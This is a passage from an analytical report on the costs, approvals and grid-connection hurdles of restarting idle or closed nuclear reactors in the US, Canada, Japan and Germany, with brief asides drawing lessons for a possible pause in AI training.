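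Eighty operators were in training that month. Constellation does not appear to have published how long their course lasts, but it was already restoring the control room simulator in September 2024 and plans to load fuel in spring 2027. Preparing operators has therefore taken nearly the whole length of the project, even with so many former employees willing to return.

### Approvals and the date

Constellation is following the process that Holtec first used at Palisades to bring a plant back from permanent closure. In November 2024 it asked the NRC for an exemption from the ban on operating. In July 2025 it submitted the main request, to restore the operating licence, and asked to give up its permission to spend decommissioning money on spent fuel and site restoration.

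The NRC and the Department of Energy finished their environmental assessment in September 2026 and found no significant impact. Constellation then still had an exemption request and three licence amendments before the NRC, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). It had filed the exemption request 22 months earlier, which is as long as the whole process took at Palisades. The second restart has not gone through the NRC faster than the first, although Constellation filed its main licence request much later in the process than Holtec did.

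Constellation expects to receive the NRC's approvals in early 2027 and to produce electricity in the second half of the year. NRC officials said at a public meeting in July 2026 that the plant was on track to produce power by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026). The current licence expires in April 2034, so it would have less than seven years left at that point. Constellation plans to apply in 2029 for an extension to 2054.

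The plant also needs river water for cooling. In June 2026 the Susquehanna River Basin Commission approved withdrawals of 73 million gallons a day, about a third of 1 per cent of the river's average flow. In a long drought the commission could order the plant to stop.

Opponents doubt the schedule and the quality of the work. Eric Epstein's group TMI Alert, one of several that submitted testimony to regulators, called the plans rushed and incomplete. Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wrote in January 2026 that the restart "will never work" because of the plant's ageing technology and the bureaucracy it faced. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Chatterjee had since become a lobbyist for solar power. The approvals granted since he wrote weaken his argument about bureaucracy.

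In the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that engineers designed most American plants for the natural disasters expected between 1970 and 1990, and that extreme weather has since become more frequent and severe. Lyman thinks owners could make the closed plants safe to run if they spent enough, but that they are not spending that much.

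Constellation has brought its restart target for Unit 1 forward by a year, while Holtec's target for Palisades has slipped by more than a year. But Constellation has not yet loaded fuel or run the final tests, and Palisades lost time at that stage.

### Losing and regaining a place on the grid

A power station needs the right to feed electricity into the grid as well as a line to carry it. PJM, the company that runs the grid in 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, grants stations "capacity interconnection rights" for the amount of power it has found it can deliver from them at peak demand without overloading any lines. A station needs these rights to take part in PJM's capacity market, which pays generators for being available.

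Exelon told PJM in May 2017 that it intended to close Unit 1. PJM studied the loss of 802.8 megawatts and found that the grid could operate without them (PJM 2019). PJM's *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026) explains that the owner of a closed station loses its grid connection rights after one year unless it applies for a new connection within that time. Under that rule, Unit 1's rights would have lapsed in September 2020, whatever the condition of the plant.

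Constellation therefore had to apply in 2025 as though it were building a new power station. It asked for 803 megawatts of capacity, almost exactly what Exelon had given up. PJM accepted the reactor as one of 51 projects in a fast track for stations that could be ready soon, which saved an estimated 14 months.

PJM's first study results arrived on 31 October 2025, more than a year after Constellation had announced the restart. PJM modelled the 2028 grid with Unit 1 and the other applicants connected, and found that the reactor would contribute to overloads on ten pieces of transmission equipment. Before the plant could count on delivering all its power, other companies would have to complete 70 grid upgrades, including hundreds of miles of new high-voltage line as far away as southern Virginia and West Virginia. The last upgrade was due on 31 December 2030, but more than half were already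 late, 21 of them by three years or more, according to Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart* quotes Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, telling investors that the connection "could be delayed into the 2030s".

The reactor could still have started in 2027, but until the upgrades were complete, PJM would have decided each year how much power the plant could deliver. This suits a nuclear plant badly because its owner orders fuel and plans maintenance long in advance and keeps hundreds of skilled people on site whatever the output. Running at reduced power for long periods can also increase vibration and wear.

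If PJM had let the plant deliver only half its output from October 2027 to the end of 2030, Constellation would have lost about 11 million megawatt-hours of sales, worth roughly $680m at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

Constellation found a way round most of the problem at Eddystone, a power station near Philadelphia about 100 miles from the reactor. It had planned to retire two oil and gas units there on 31 May 2025, but the day before, the US energy secretary ordered it to keep them available because of a shortage of generation. The same series of orders barred the units from counting as capacity, so they could not use their 760 megawatts of rights.

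Rights can move between distant stations because electricity from each spreads over many lines. Suppose an old station puts 400 megawatts on line A and 400 on line B, while a new one puts 400 on line A and 400 on line C. If the new station takes over the old one's rights, PJM no longer holds it responsible for an overload on line A, because it only replaces a flow the grid already has to allow for. The new station is still responsible for an overload on line C. Constellation's engineers compared how the reactor and Eddystone each affected every overloaded piece of equipment and arrived at the following plan.

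| Overloaded equipment | Constellation's remedy, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seven facilities at 500 kilovolts | Transfer of Eddystone's rights, together with updates to PJM's grid model |
| The 230-kilovolt line from Jackson to Three Mile Island | An upgrade at Constellation's expense, for about $100m |
| A second facility at 230 kilovolts | Another company's transmission project, due in June 2027 |
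| A third facility at 230 kilovolts | None yet |

The transfer would free the reactor from at least 30 of the 70 upgrades, including some of the largest. But PJM's rules did not allow an applicant to change the source of its rights partway through the studies. Withdrawing and applying again would have delayed a connection agreement until at least February 2028, so on 31 March 2026 Constellation asked FERC, which regulates the interstate grid, to waive the rules.

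PJM did not oppose the request. It said it had not reviewed Constellation's calculations, that its own studies would decide the outcome, and that FERC should limit any waiver to this one case. PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that watches for abuses of market power, objected, arguing that the request failed FERC's tests for a waiver, including the one that a waiver must not harm others, according to Utility Dive.

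FERC granted the waiver on 1 June 2026, finding that the transfer would not harm third parties and would put idle rights to better use. According to Utility Dive, FERC said only that the transfer "may reduce or eliminate" the upgrades on which the reactor depended. PJM expected to finish its last study on 28 December 2026 and to conclude an agreement by the end of February 2027. Because PJM modelled the grid from June 2028, a plant that starts earlier will need a yearly study at first.

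Constellation was fortunate to have this remedy. It owned another station in the right part of the grid, and a federal order had kept that station open while leaving its rights unused. The company called the situation a "one-time opportunity". An owner with a single plant would have had to wait for the new lines or buy rights from someone else.

Exelon could have kept Unit 1's grid connection rights past the first year by applying for a new connection in time, but it was then preparing the plant for sixty years of storage. An idle facility can lose external resources, such as grid connection rights, on a fixed date, however well its crew maintains the equipment. These may also be harder to regain than to keep, because demand for them can grow during the halt. Different rules would apply to a paused training cluster because it draws power instead of supplying it, but other customers would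 want its grid connection too.

### Duane Arnold

Duane Arnold in Iowa is the third closed American reactor whose owner is trying to restart it. The 601-megawatt plant began operating in 1975, and its owner, NextEra Energy, planned to close it in October 2020. Replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind, was expected to save customers $300m. That August a windstorm damaged the cooling towers, and NextEra shut the plant two months early.

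In July 2024 NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, said he would consider restarting Duane Arnold only if it was "essentially risk-free". The company has since gone ahead, with a technology company under contract to buy the power. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4bn for the restarts of Palisades, Unit 1 and Duane Arnold. Palisades accounts for $1.52bn and Unit 1 for $1bn, which leaves up to $1.9bn for Duane Arnold. This suggests that Duane Arnold's restart will cost at least as much as Constellation's restart of Unit 1, even though the reactor is more than a quarter smaller.

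NextEra also needed FERC's help to reconnect Duane Arnold to the grid. The Midwest's grid operator has a shorter procedure for replacing one generator with another at the same site, but Duane Arnold did not meet its conditions. FERC waived them in 2025, and Constellation cited that decision as a precedent in its own request.

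## Reactors laid up for years in Ontario, Alabama and Japan

The owners of Palisades, Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Duane Arnold gave up their authority to run those reactors. Other owners kept their licences while their reactors sat idle for years, either planning to use them again or keeping that option open. Nine such reactors in Ontario and Alabama returned to service between 1991 and 2012, so their final costs are on record. Japan's reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and fewer than half of those not retired have run again.

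### Eight idle reactors in Ontario

In 1997 an assessment of Ontario's nuclear plants found that they performed far below the world's best. Ontario Hydro, the provincial power company that owned them, decided to lay up the four reactors at Pickering A, near Toronto, and the three still working at Bruce A, on Lake Huron, so that it could concentrate its resources on its other plants. The federal regulator also would not let Pickering A run beyond the end of 1997 unless Ontario Hydro improved its shutdown system. Bruce A's fourth reactor, Bruce 2, had already stopped in October 1995. According to Power Magazine, one reason was damage from a lead blanket left inside its steam generators during an outage in 1986.

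Ontario Hydro removed the fuel from the Bruce A reactors but left it in those at Pickering A, because managers expected Pickering to return first. *Report of the Pickering "A" Review Panel* (Epp, Barnes and Jeffrey, 2003), written for Ontario's energy minister, traced this choice to a belief that the outage would be fairly short. Leaving the fuel in place gained Pickering almost no time, since Pickering 4 returned in September 2003 and Bruce 4 in October.

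The public reviews don't give a yearly cost for these lay-ups, but there is an estimate for a similar one. In 2005 the province agreed to pay for laying up the four newer reactors at Bruce B if they stopped running at the end of 2018. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *The Bruce Power Refurbishment Agreement* (2007) put the cost at C$2.6bn over 17 years, including the pay of 344 staff. That is about C$38m per reactor a year, or C$49 per kilowatt of capacity a year. The province's technical advisers thought the number of staff was unreasonably high.

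A more complete shutdown would have cost less. The energy ministry told the auditors that the operator could remove the fuel, drain and dry the systems, seal the reactor building and keep only caretakers on site, with just the heating and a few pieces of equipment running. The operator would have needed the nuclear regulator's consent for this, because its licence specified how to supervise an idle reactor.

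### Pickering A and its eleven cost estimates

In August 1997, before the lay-up was complete, Ontario Hydro's board approved work towards restarting all four Pickering A reactors for C$780m, with the first due back in June 2000. By August 1999 the estimate had risen to C$1.1bn, partly because it now included C$200m of running costs before startup that earlier figures had left out. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which had taken over the plant, allotted C$457m to Unit 4 and the systems shared by all four reactors, and between C$211m and C$219m to each of the other three.

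Unit 4 returned more than two years late and cost C$1.25bn. During the project, the board received 11 estimates of the total cost and 13 return dates for Unit 4. The prospective general contractor had given an early warning of higher costs in December 1999, with a preliminary estimate equivalent to C$1.8bn for the four units. A team led by OPG cut that estimate by about 30 per cent in three weeks.

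Epp and colleagues blamed OPG's board and managers. OPG had treated the restart as an outage, although it was a construction project that altered almost every system in the plant. The company had no project execution plan, and builders began arriving 18 months before the engineers had finished the designs for Unit 4. Planners later cancelled 15,000 of the 43,000 tasks they had drawn up. On some days workers queued for up to three hours at the security gate.

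OPG also misjudged the regulator. It allowed three months for approval and assumed that it would not need a formal environmental assessment. In July 1999 the regulator told OPG that it would need one. The assessment took 19 months and licensing another nine. OPG held back spending while the outcome was uncertain, but it did not use the time to finish the designs. In May 2000 the regulator also insisted that OPG complete all the restart work, including fire protection, before the reactor ran. OPG had hoped to do some of it afterwards.

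Unit 1's restart went better but was still expensive. Major construction began in July 2004, and the reactor entered commercial service in November 2005. Ontario Power Generation reported spending C$994m, plus about C$20m because inspectors found unexpected thinning in the feeder pipes, which carry water to and from the reactor core. The total was almost five times the 1999 estimate of C$213m, even though Unit 4's budget had already covered the shared systems.

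OPG abandoned Units 2 and 3 in August 2005. Its chief executive, Jim Hankinson, said restarting them was technically feasible and they could run safely for several years, but "we don't see a sound business case" (Nuclear Engineering International, *Pickering reactor overhaul abandoned on cost grounds*). The company preferred to spend its money and expertise on its ten working reactors. It wrote off C$63m for the two units and another C$57m for parts and materials it no longer needed. Workers then began removing the fuel and heavy water, which had stayed in the reactors for nearly eight years in case of a restart.

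### A quick restart and a full rebuild at Bruce A

A private partnership, Bruce Power, leased the Bruce site in 2001 and restarted Units 3 and 4 for C$720m. Unit 4 returned in October 2003 and Unit 3 in January 2004. Each restart cost less than a third as much as Pickering 4's, and each reactor produced about 750 megawatts, compared with 515 for a Pickering reactor.

Bruce Power kept the price down partly by leaving worn major components in place. The auditors noted that it had not replaced the fuel channels (the tubes that hold the fuel) or the steam generators, although both had limited the plant's output since the late 1980s. Unit 3 was therefore due for a C$1.15bn refurbishment around 2009, and Unit 4 for C$350m of new steam generators.

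The partnership chose a full refurbishment of Units 1 and 2, meant to provide 25 more years of operation. The 2005 agreement with the province assumed a cost of C$2.75bn. A consultant's risk analysis had put the likely cost at C$2.5bn, with a 10 per cent chance of reaching C$2.8bn, and fixed-price contracts covered more than 70 per cent of the work. By 2010 the estimate had reached C$4.8bn, according to World Nuclear News' *Refurbished Bruce approaching full strength*. The reactors returned in September and October 2012, about three years late. Unit 1 had been idle for almost 15 years and Unit 2 for 17.

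Much of this cost would have arisen even without a halt. Candu reactors, the Canadian type used at both plants, need a major refurbishment after about 25 years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Mixed fortunes for Canadian reactors*. Units 1 and 2 had not reached that age when they were halted, but the new owner had little reason to restart them for a few years and then stop them again for refurbishment.

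### Browns Ferry 1

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, shut all three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1985 because of management and operational problems. It restarted Unit 2 in 1991 and Unit 3 in 1995. Unit 1 stayed idle with its fuel removed and its key systems in lay-up, except for equipment the other two reactors needed. In 2002 TVA's board decided that restarting it would cost less than building new generating capacity.

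The project took five years, as planned, and Unit 1 started on 22 May 2007. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Unit 1 Operating Issues* (2008) put the cost at about $1.84bn, close to the $1.8bn TVA had projected. Crews replaced 200 miles of electrical cable and eight miles of pipe, and replaced or refurbished the large pumps and motors. They worked more than 15 million hours on the plant, on top of 4 million hours of engineering and design, according to TVA (2007).

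TVA had the advantage of having already restarted two reactors. Before approving the third restart, it spent six months on a detailed estimate with engineers who knew the site. It then hired the core team from the Unit 3 restart and copied the designs already used on the other reactors. Jon Rupert, who ran the project, said this saved 18 per cent of the design cost, according to ENR's *With Lessons Learned on Two Restarts, Third Time's a Charm*. Standard designs also let operators run all three reactors the same way.

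The reactor still shut down suddenly five times in the first six months after it restarted, and the NRC put it under extra oversight. The inspector general examined whether bonuses for meeting deadlines had led to rushed work, but found no sign that they had. Two of the shutdowns involved faults in the original design. A third began with a fitting that workers had installed wrongly during the first construction, and a fourth with one installed wrongly during the restart. The fifth happened because a wooden support was missing, and a tube rubbed against a metal hanger until the tube wore through. The inspector general did not attribute any of the five to corrosion during the 22 idle years.

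### Japan after 2011

Japan had 54 power reactors when an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Most of the others kept running until their next routine inspection and then did not get permission to start again. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at Ohi operated from July 2012 until September 2013, after which the country had no nuclear power for almost two years.

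A new safety agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, brought in stricter rules in July 2013. Owners had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power and cooling, and build a separate protected facility from which staff could control a reactor after a terrorist attack. Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under these rules, in August 2015. It had to shut down again in March 2020 because its owner missed the deadline for the anti-terrorism facility. By February 2026, 15 reactors had restarted under the new rules. Owners had retired 21 of the original 54, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

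The accounts of Japan Atomic Power, which sells electricity only to other utilities, give a rough idea of what the idle years cost. Its reactors have produced no electricity since May 2011, but its customers have kept paying it basic charges of around ¥100bn a year. Its two unretired reactors have a combined capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, so the charges come to some ¥44,000 per kilowatt each year, or $400 at ¥110 to the dollar. This is far more than the estimate for Bruce B because the charges support the whole company, including its depreciation and its closed reactors, so lay-up alone must cost much less.

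Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the coast of Niigata prefecture, requires many separate permissions. It is the world's largest nuclear plant, with seven reactors and a capacity of about 8,200 megawatts. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), also owned the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. An earthquake had already stopped the whole plant in 2007, and Units 2, 3 and 4 have not run since. TEPCO chose to restart the two newest reactors, Units 6 and 7.

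| Date | Step towards restarting Unit 6 |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | The reactor stops for inspection, the last at the site to do so |
| September 2013 | TEPCO applies for a safety review under the new rules |
| December 2017 | The regulator approves the basic design of the upgrades |
| April 2021 | The regulator bars TEPCO from moving fuel because of security failures |
| December 2023 | The regulator lifts the ban |
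| June 2025 | TEPCO loads the fuel |
| November and December 2025 | Niigata's governor agrees to the restart, and the prefectural assembly supports the decision |
| 21 January 2026 | The reactor starts, but TEPCO soon shuts it down after an alarm in the control rod system |
| 9 February 2026 | The reactor starts again |

The restart came more than eight years after the main safety approval. Physical work took up part of that time, but TEPCO also had to regain the trust of the regulator and the prefecture. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and intruder detection equipment had been out of order. In Japan, the governor's consent is customary rather than legally required, but no utility has been willing to restart a reactor without it.

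Unit 7 was technically ready before Unit 6, with fuel in its core by April 2024. It could run without its anti-terrorism facility only until October 2025, and TEPCO could not get local consent for a restart before then. TEPCO did not expect to finish the facility until 2029, so it switched its efforts to Unit 6, which had a later deadline.

In 2019 TEPCO estimated that safety work at the plant would cost about ¥1.17 trillion, most of it for Units 6 and 7. Dividing the whole sum by the two units' combined 2,712 megawatts gives ¥431,000 per kilowatt, or about $3,900 at the same exchange rate. Spread over Unit 6's 14 idle years, that is about $280 per kilowatt per year, excluding staff and upkeep.

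TEPCO also needed people who could run the reactor. After such a long halt, many of the operators had never controlled a working one. They could practise startups and accident response on a full-scale simulator, and TEPCO sent some to thermal power stations to get used to the heat, noise and vibration of working machinery. Once reactors restarted elsewhere in Japan, utilities could also send staff to watch them run, which had been impossible between 2013 and 2015, when no reactor in the country was operating.

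### Decay, overdue work and new rules

The lists of work at these plants suggest that decay during the halt accounted for a fairly small part of the cost of restarting them.

| Work | Main reason for it |
|---|---|
| Pickering A: sprinklers, and steel supports for walls in case of an earthquake | Higher safety requirements |
| Pickering A: backlog of maintenance and out-of-date engineering documents | Neglect before the halt |
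| Pickering A: system for cleaning the condenser | Improvement |
| Bruce 1 and 2: fuel channels and steam generators | Wear from earlier operation, and a longer working life |
| Browns Ferry 1: contaminated pipes | Replacement was easier than refurbishing them and proving the welds sound |
| Browns Ferry 1: control panels | Matching the other two reactors |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: tsunami protection, backup cooling and the anti-terrorism facility | Rules written during the halt |

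Some jobs had more than one cause. At Pickering A, OPG replaced PVC-coated cables because they did not meet current standards, but the cables also had a limited life inside the reactor building. Overhauling a turbine after six idle years may repair wear from earlier operation as well as rust that formed during the shutdown. Epp and colleagues could not attribute Pickering's overruns to particular causes because OPG's cost accounts were not detailed enough.

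Bruce 3 and 4 help to set an upper limit on the cost of decay. Their entire restart cost C$480 per kilowatt after about 5.7 idle years, so even if all the money went on repairing damage from the halt, decay cost no more than C$84 per kilowatt for each idle year. Pickering 4 stood idle for about as long, but its restart cost some C$2,430 per kilowatt. Unless the Pickering lay-up was far worse, most of the difference must come from the shared systems, the overdue work, the stricter requirements and bad management. The limit applies only to reactors preserved as well as those at Bruce and idle for that length of time.

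New rules are also hard to separate from old rules that an owner had not yet met. Before Browns Ferry 1 could restart, the NRC required TVA to settle a long list of safety questions. Some arose from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, six years before the reactor stopped, and TVA would have had to deal with those even if the reactor had kept running. At Pickering A, the demand for a better shutdown system also came before the lay-up.

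Japan is the clearest case of rules that changed during a halt. Its reactors were mostly in normal use when they stopped, and the regulator wrote the new requirements while they were idle. The Fukushima accident, not the halt, led to those requirements, and a reactor that had kept running would have needed many of the same upgrades. But the halt changed the timing. The owner of a working reactor can often negotiate a schedule and pay for upgrades out of the reactor's income, while the owner of an idle one has to finish most of the work before it earns anything.

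Governments would probably use an AI pause to write new rules for training, so developers should expect to pay for compliance before they resume, even if their equipment has not deteriorated.

### Whether longer halts cost more to reverse

The table below gives the cost of each restart, unadjusted for inflation. It uses assumed capacities of 515 megawatts per reactor at Pickering, 750 at Bruce A and 1,155 at Browns Ferry. The figures for Browns Ferry 2 and 3 come from ENR.

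| Reactor | Years idle | Restart cost | Cost per kilowatt | Per kilowatt and idle year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce 3 and 4 | 5.7 | C$720m | C$480 | C$84 |
| Pickering 4 | 5.8 | C$1,250m | C$2,430 | C$420 |
| Pickering 1 | 7.9 | C$1,014m | C$1,970 | C$250 |
| Bruce 1 and 2 | 16 (average) | C$4,800m | C$3,200 | C$200 |
| Browns Ferry 2 | 6 | $1,400m | $1,210 | $200 |
| Browns Ferry 3 | 10 | $1,300m | $1,130 | $110 |
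| Browns Ferry 1 | 22 | $1,840m | $1,590 | $70 |

Browns Ferry offers the best test, since one owner stopped three reactors of similar design there in the same year. Adjusted for US consumer prices, in 2007 money, it cost roughly $2.2bn to restart the reactor that stood idle for six years, $1.8bn for the one idle for ten, and $1.8bn for Unit 1, which was idle for 22. Unit 1 cost the most before adjusting for inflation. ENR reported that its restart included considerably more work than the earlier ones.

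At Browns Ferry, the cost per idle year was almost two thirds lower for the longest halt than for the shortest, as one would expect if most of the cost is fixed. If decay were the main expense, the cost per idle year would stay roughly level or rise with longer halts. Once an owner has decided to inspect everything, bring it up to current standards and replace whatever is doubtful, a few more years of corrosion add little to the cost.

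Experience could hide some effect of the time spent idle, because the reactors that waited longest also benefited from the lessons of earlier restarts. This is also true at Pickering, where Unit 1 was idle for two years longer than Unit 4 but cost less to restart. At Bruce, the cost per kilowatt was almost seven times as high after 16 years idle as after six, but the later project rebuilt the reactors to run for 25 years, while the earlier one got a few more years from worn reactors.

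The sample is also biased, because it contains only reactors that somebody thought worth restarting. OPG gave up on Pickering 2 and 3 in 2005, by which time it knew how much a restart actually cost. Both had been idle for nearly eight years, as had Pickering 1, which OPG was about to return to service, so the length of the shutdown cannot explain why only Pickering 1 of the three ran again.

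## Germany's last reactors, from proposed reserve to demolition

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's parliament set a closing date for every reactor, the latest being 31 December 2022. Three were still running in the summer of 2022: Isar 2 in Bavaria, Neckarwestheim 2 in Baden-Württemberg and Emsland in Lower Saxony. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and gas was short, so the government proposed holding two of the three in reserve for the winter. It dropped the idea after six weeks. All three reactors ran until 15 April 2023 instead, and their owners are now dismantling them.

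### A reserve for one winter

Robert Habeck, the economics minister and a member of the Green party, announced the reserve on 5 September 2022. Germany's four grid operators had just tested how the power system would cope with a bad winter, and found that it could run short for some hours. According to OSW, a Polish think tank, the operators said that keeping all three reactors running until the end of winter would help. Under Habeck's more limited plan, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 would stop generating at the end of the year, as the law required, but stay available until mid-April. Habeck still thought a crisis "very improbable", Rappler (2022) reported.

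The economics ministry agreed detailed terms with the two operators on 27 September (BMWK 2022). The government would use its own judgement to decide by the end of the year whether it needed the reactors, based on how many French reactors were working, how much coal-fired capacity had returned to the market, whether gas and coal plants were available, and how much electricity Germany was likely to use. The French figures worried Habeck most. The original assumption had been 50 gigawatts of French nuclear capacity that winter, but France's grid operator now expected 45 gigawatts for two weeks in January and 40 by the end of February, which matched the worst case in the German test. Habeck said that Germany would probably have to use the reserve.

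The operators would earn money from selling electricity if the reactors ran, and the state would reimburse the necessary costs of keeping them ready if they did not. The ministry does not appear to have published an expected total. With 600 people at each plant and €200,000 per worker a year, staff for three and a half months would have cost about €70m for both reactors. The operators expected the two reactors to generate a total of 3.7 million megawatt-hours in early 2023, so leaving them idle would also have meant losing electricity worth about €555m at an assumed price of €150 per megawatt-hour. Veronika Grimm, one of the government's economic advisers, argued that the reactors should run because only then would they lower electricity prices. The government replied that the effect on prices would be small.

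### The operator's objection and the government's reply

PreussenElektra, the subsidiary of the power company E.ON that ran Isar 2, wrote to the ministry that the plan was "technically unfeasible" because the plant could not be turned off and on again as needed. Clean Energy Wire's *German econ min "astonished" by nuclear plant operator's objection to emergency reserve* reported the letter and Habeck's irritation at it.

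The difficulty was the age of the fuel. A reactor begins each fuel cycle with more reactive fuel than it needs, and boric acid in the cooling water absorbs the surplus neutrons. As the fuel burns, the surplus shrinks and operators dilute the acid to compensate (Kosowski and Seidl, 2022, *Der Streckbetrieb*). Near the end of the cycle there is hardly any acid left to remove. The reactor can keep running for some weeks at falling power, but it has very little spare reactivity for restarting after a shutdown.

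In a response published by BMWK (2022), Habeck said on 7 September that the government would make one decision and would not switch the plants on and off. He could not see why a shutdown would be impossible in a reserve, since PreussenElektra had written in August that Isar 2 would need a brief shutdown if it kept generating into 2023. He also said that the plant's last full inspection was in October 2021, and that if the company feared another inspection would uncover faults, that raised "entirely different questions".

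The second answer left out the timing. A question in the Bavarian parliament that September was based on the assumption that Isar 2 could not restart after a shutdown in November or later, and the final terms required the repair shutdown by the end of October. Habeck had also said the decision to use the reserve might come in January or February, by which time Isar 2 would have stopped. A single restart then would have run into the problem PreussenElektra described.

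Under the terms of 27 September, Isar 2 would keep running into the new year without stopping if the government wanted it, at about 95 per cent of its capacity, falling to about 50 per cent by early March. Only Neckarwestheim 2 would stop and restart. EnBW, which ran that reactor, would shut it on 31 December and rearrange its partly used fuel before any restart, according to the company's *Agreement on nuclear power plant deployment reserve*. The reactor could then deliver about 70 per cent of its capacity at first. The reserve had begun as warm standby for both reactors, but for Isar 2 it had become an option to postpone closure.

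### Continued operation until April 2023

On 17 October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the governing coalition's argument by deciding that all three reactors, including Emsland, could run until 15 April 2023 at the latest. In a written answer to the opposition dated the next day, *Ergebnisse des zweiten Stresstests* (Bundesregierung, 2022), the government said that talks had cleared up its misunderstanding with PreussenElektra. Asked how the reserve differed technically from continued operation, it said only that the decision would have come in late November or early December.

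Neckarwestheim 2 still stopped on 31 December so that EnBW could rearrange its fuel, and it restarted in January. But under the new plan, no reactor had to stand idle while the government decided whether it was needed. The plan also left the government with no arrangement for keeping reactors on standby after April. No company had agreed to preserve a reactor, and nobody had promised to pay for it.

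### What happened after the closure

| Date | Step | What reversing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2023 | The right to generate expires at the last three reactors | A change in the law, and probably new approvals |
| April 2023 to September 2024 | State ministries issue dismantling permits for the three | New permits, and a halt to the work |
| 2024 | PreussenElektra chemically cleans the radioactive systems at Isar 2 | Inspection, and replacement of any damaged parts |
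| By March 2025 | Isar 2 is down to about 220 full-time staff | Recruitment and years of training |
| 25 October 2025 | The power company RWE blows up both cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria | New cooling towers |
| Still going on in 2026 | Owners dismantle equipment at the last three reactors | Replacement of each missing part |

The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026) gives the permit dates. *Rückbau und Möglichkeit der Reaktivierung der bayerischen Atomkraftwerke* (2025), the Bavarian environment ministry's answer to a member of the state parliament, gives the dates for cleaning and staff.

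The first two steps changed only the plants' legal status, which parliament could reverse without touching any equipment. Replacing lost staff is costly and slow, especially since Germany has also closed most of its training facilities for reactor operators. Peters and Klute (2026) favour a return to nuclear power but accept in *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler* that new operators would at first have to train on simulators abroad.

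The cleaning is harder to classify. It removes radioactive deposits from the insides of pipes and vessels so that dismantling crews receive smaller doses. Nobody can undo it, but that matters only if the chemicals also damaged the metal. The Bavarian ministry wrote in March 2025 that it knew of no safety reason against further use of the reactor pressure vessels. It based this on regular inspections from when the plants were operating, and did not discuss the cleaning's effect on the vessels.

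A plant's owner can replace a component that has been cut up. A restart becomes technically impossible only when the missing parts include the reactor vessel and the structures around it, because replacing those amounts to building a new reactor. Early dismantling at Palisades stayed reversible for this reason. Isar 2 is due to finish its nuclear dismantling in 2037 and Gundremmingen C in 2040. The most visible demolition is a poor guide to a plant's condition. Gundremmingen C has lost its cooling towers, but the chemical cleaning of its systems is not planned until 2029 or later.

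Isar 2's operator, PreussenElektra, may at first have thought a restart would be fairly easy. In a question printed in Bundesregierung (2024), opposition members cited a press report that the company had offered to reconnect the reactor by the end of October 2023 and sell its power for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to the same press report, the government refused. By November 2024, German utilities were telling reporters that restarting closed reactors was "not economically viable", according to S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024).

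### Whether the reactors could still return

Supporters of a restart have estimated how many reactors could return and how soon. The Radiant Energy Group, a think tank, concluded in *Restarting Germany's nuclear Reactors* (2024) that nine could run again by the end of 2032. It estimated that if dismantling stopped immediately, Brokdorf could return by the end of 2025, and Emsland and Grohnde by the end of 2028. According to Brussels Signal's *German nuclear group wants power plants back online by 2030* (2025), KernD, the German nuclear industry's association, proposed restarting up to six reactors by 2030, at a cost of €1bn to €3bn each, depending on how far the plants had been run down.

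In June 2026 a report by Radiant and Nuklearia, a German group that campaigns for nuclear power, raised the number to as many as 14, assuming that dismantling would stop in January 2027. Former managers of Emsland, Brokdorf and other plants used it to support a letter to the chancellor, Friedrich Merz. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports their main argument, which is that the sites, buildings and many components still exist. Industry also still knows how to maintain, fuel and staff the reactors, they say, because others of German or similar design are running in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

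The number of reactors said to be recoverable rose from nine to 14 in eighteen months, while dismantling continued. The later estimate must therefore allow for replacing more equipment. Radiant's cost estimate also looks low. *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD party, cites Radiant's figure of about €19bn for 12 gigawatts, or roughly €1,600 per kilowatt. Constellation has budgeted about $2,000 per kilowatt for Three Mile Island Unit 1, even though that reactor kept most of its machinery.

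The most fundamental objection to a restart comes from Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of the federal government's reactor safety department. In a legal opinion for an anti-nuclear group, Renneberg (2025) argued that the 2011 law had extinguished the plants' right to generate electricity. Restoring that right would mean judging the plants against current science and technology, as for a new licence, and he held that reactors designed decades ago could not pass. If he is right, replacing everything the owners have removed would not be enough. Parliament could write a different test into the law, but it would then have to defend a lower safety standard than it demands of new reactors.

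The Greens called Radiant's study pseudoscientific in a May 2026 committee report from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and said it relied on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. Merz said in March 2026 that the decision to leave nuclear power was "irreversible", although he regretted it. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, wants small new reactors but has ruled out going back to the old ones.

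Most of these statements concern law and money. The operators call a restart uneconomic, and Merz said it could not happen because of earlier governments' decisions. The former managers concede that the operators have no interest in a restart under present rules, but say other investors do. The engineers can therefore be right that a restart is possible, and the owners right that it will not happen. No German reactor has an owner that wants a restart or a buyer for the power, whereas each American restart had both before the owner had all its approvals.

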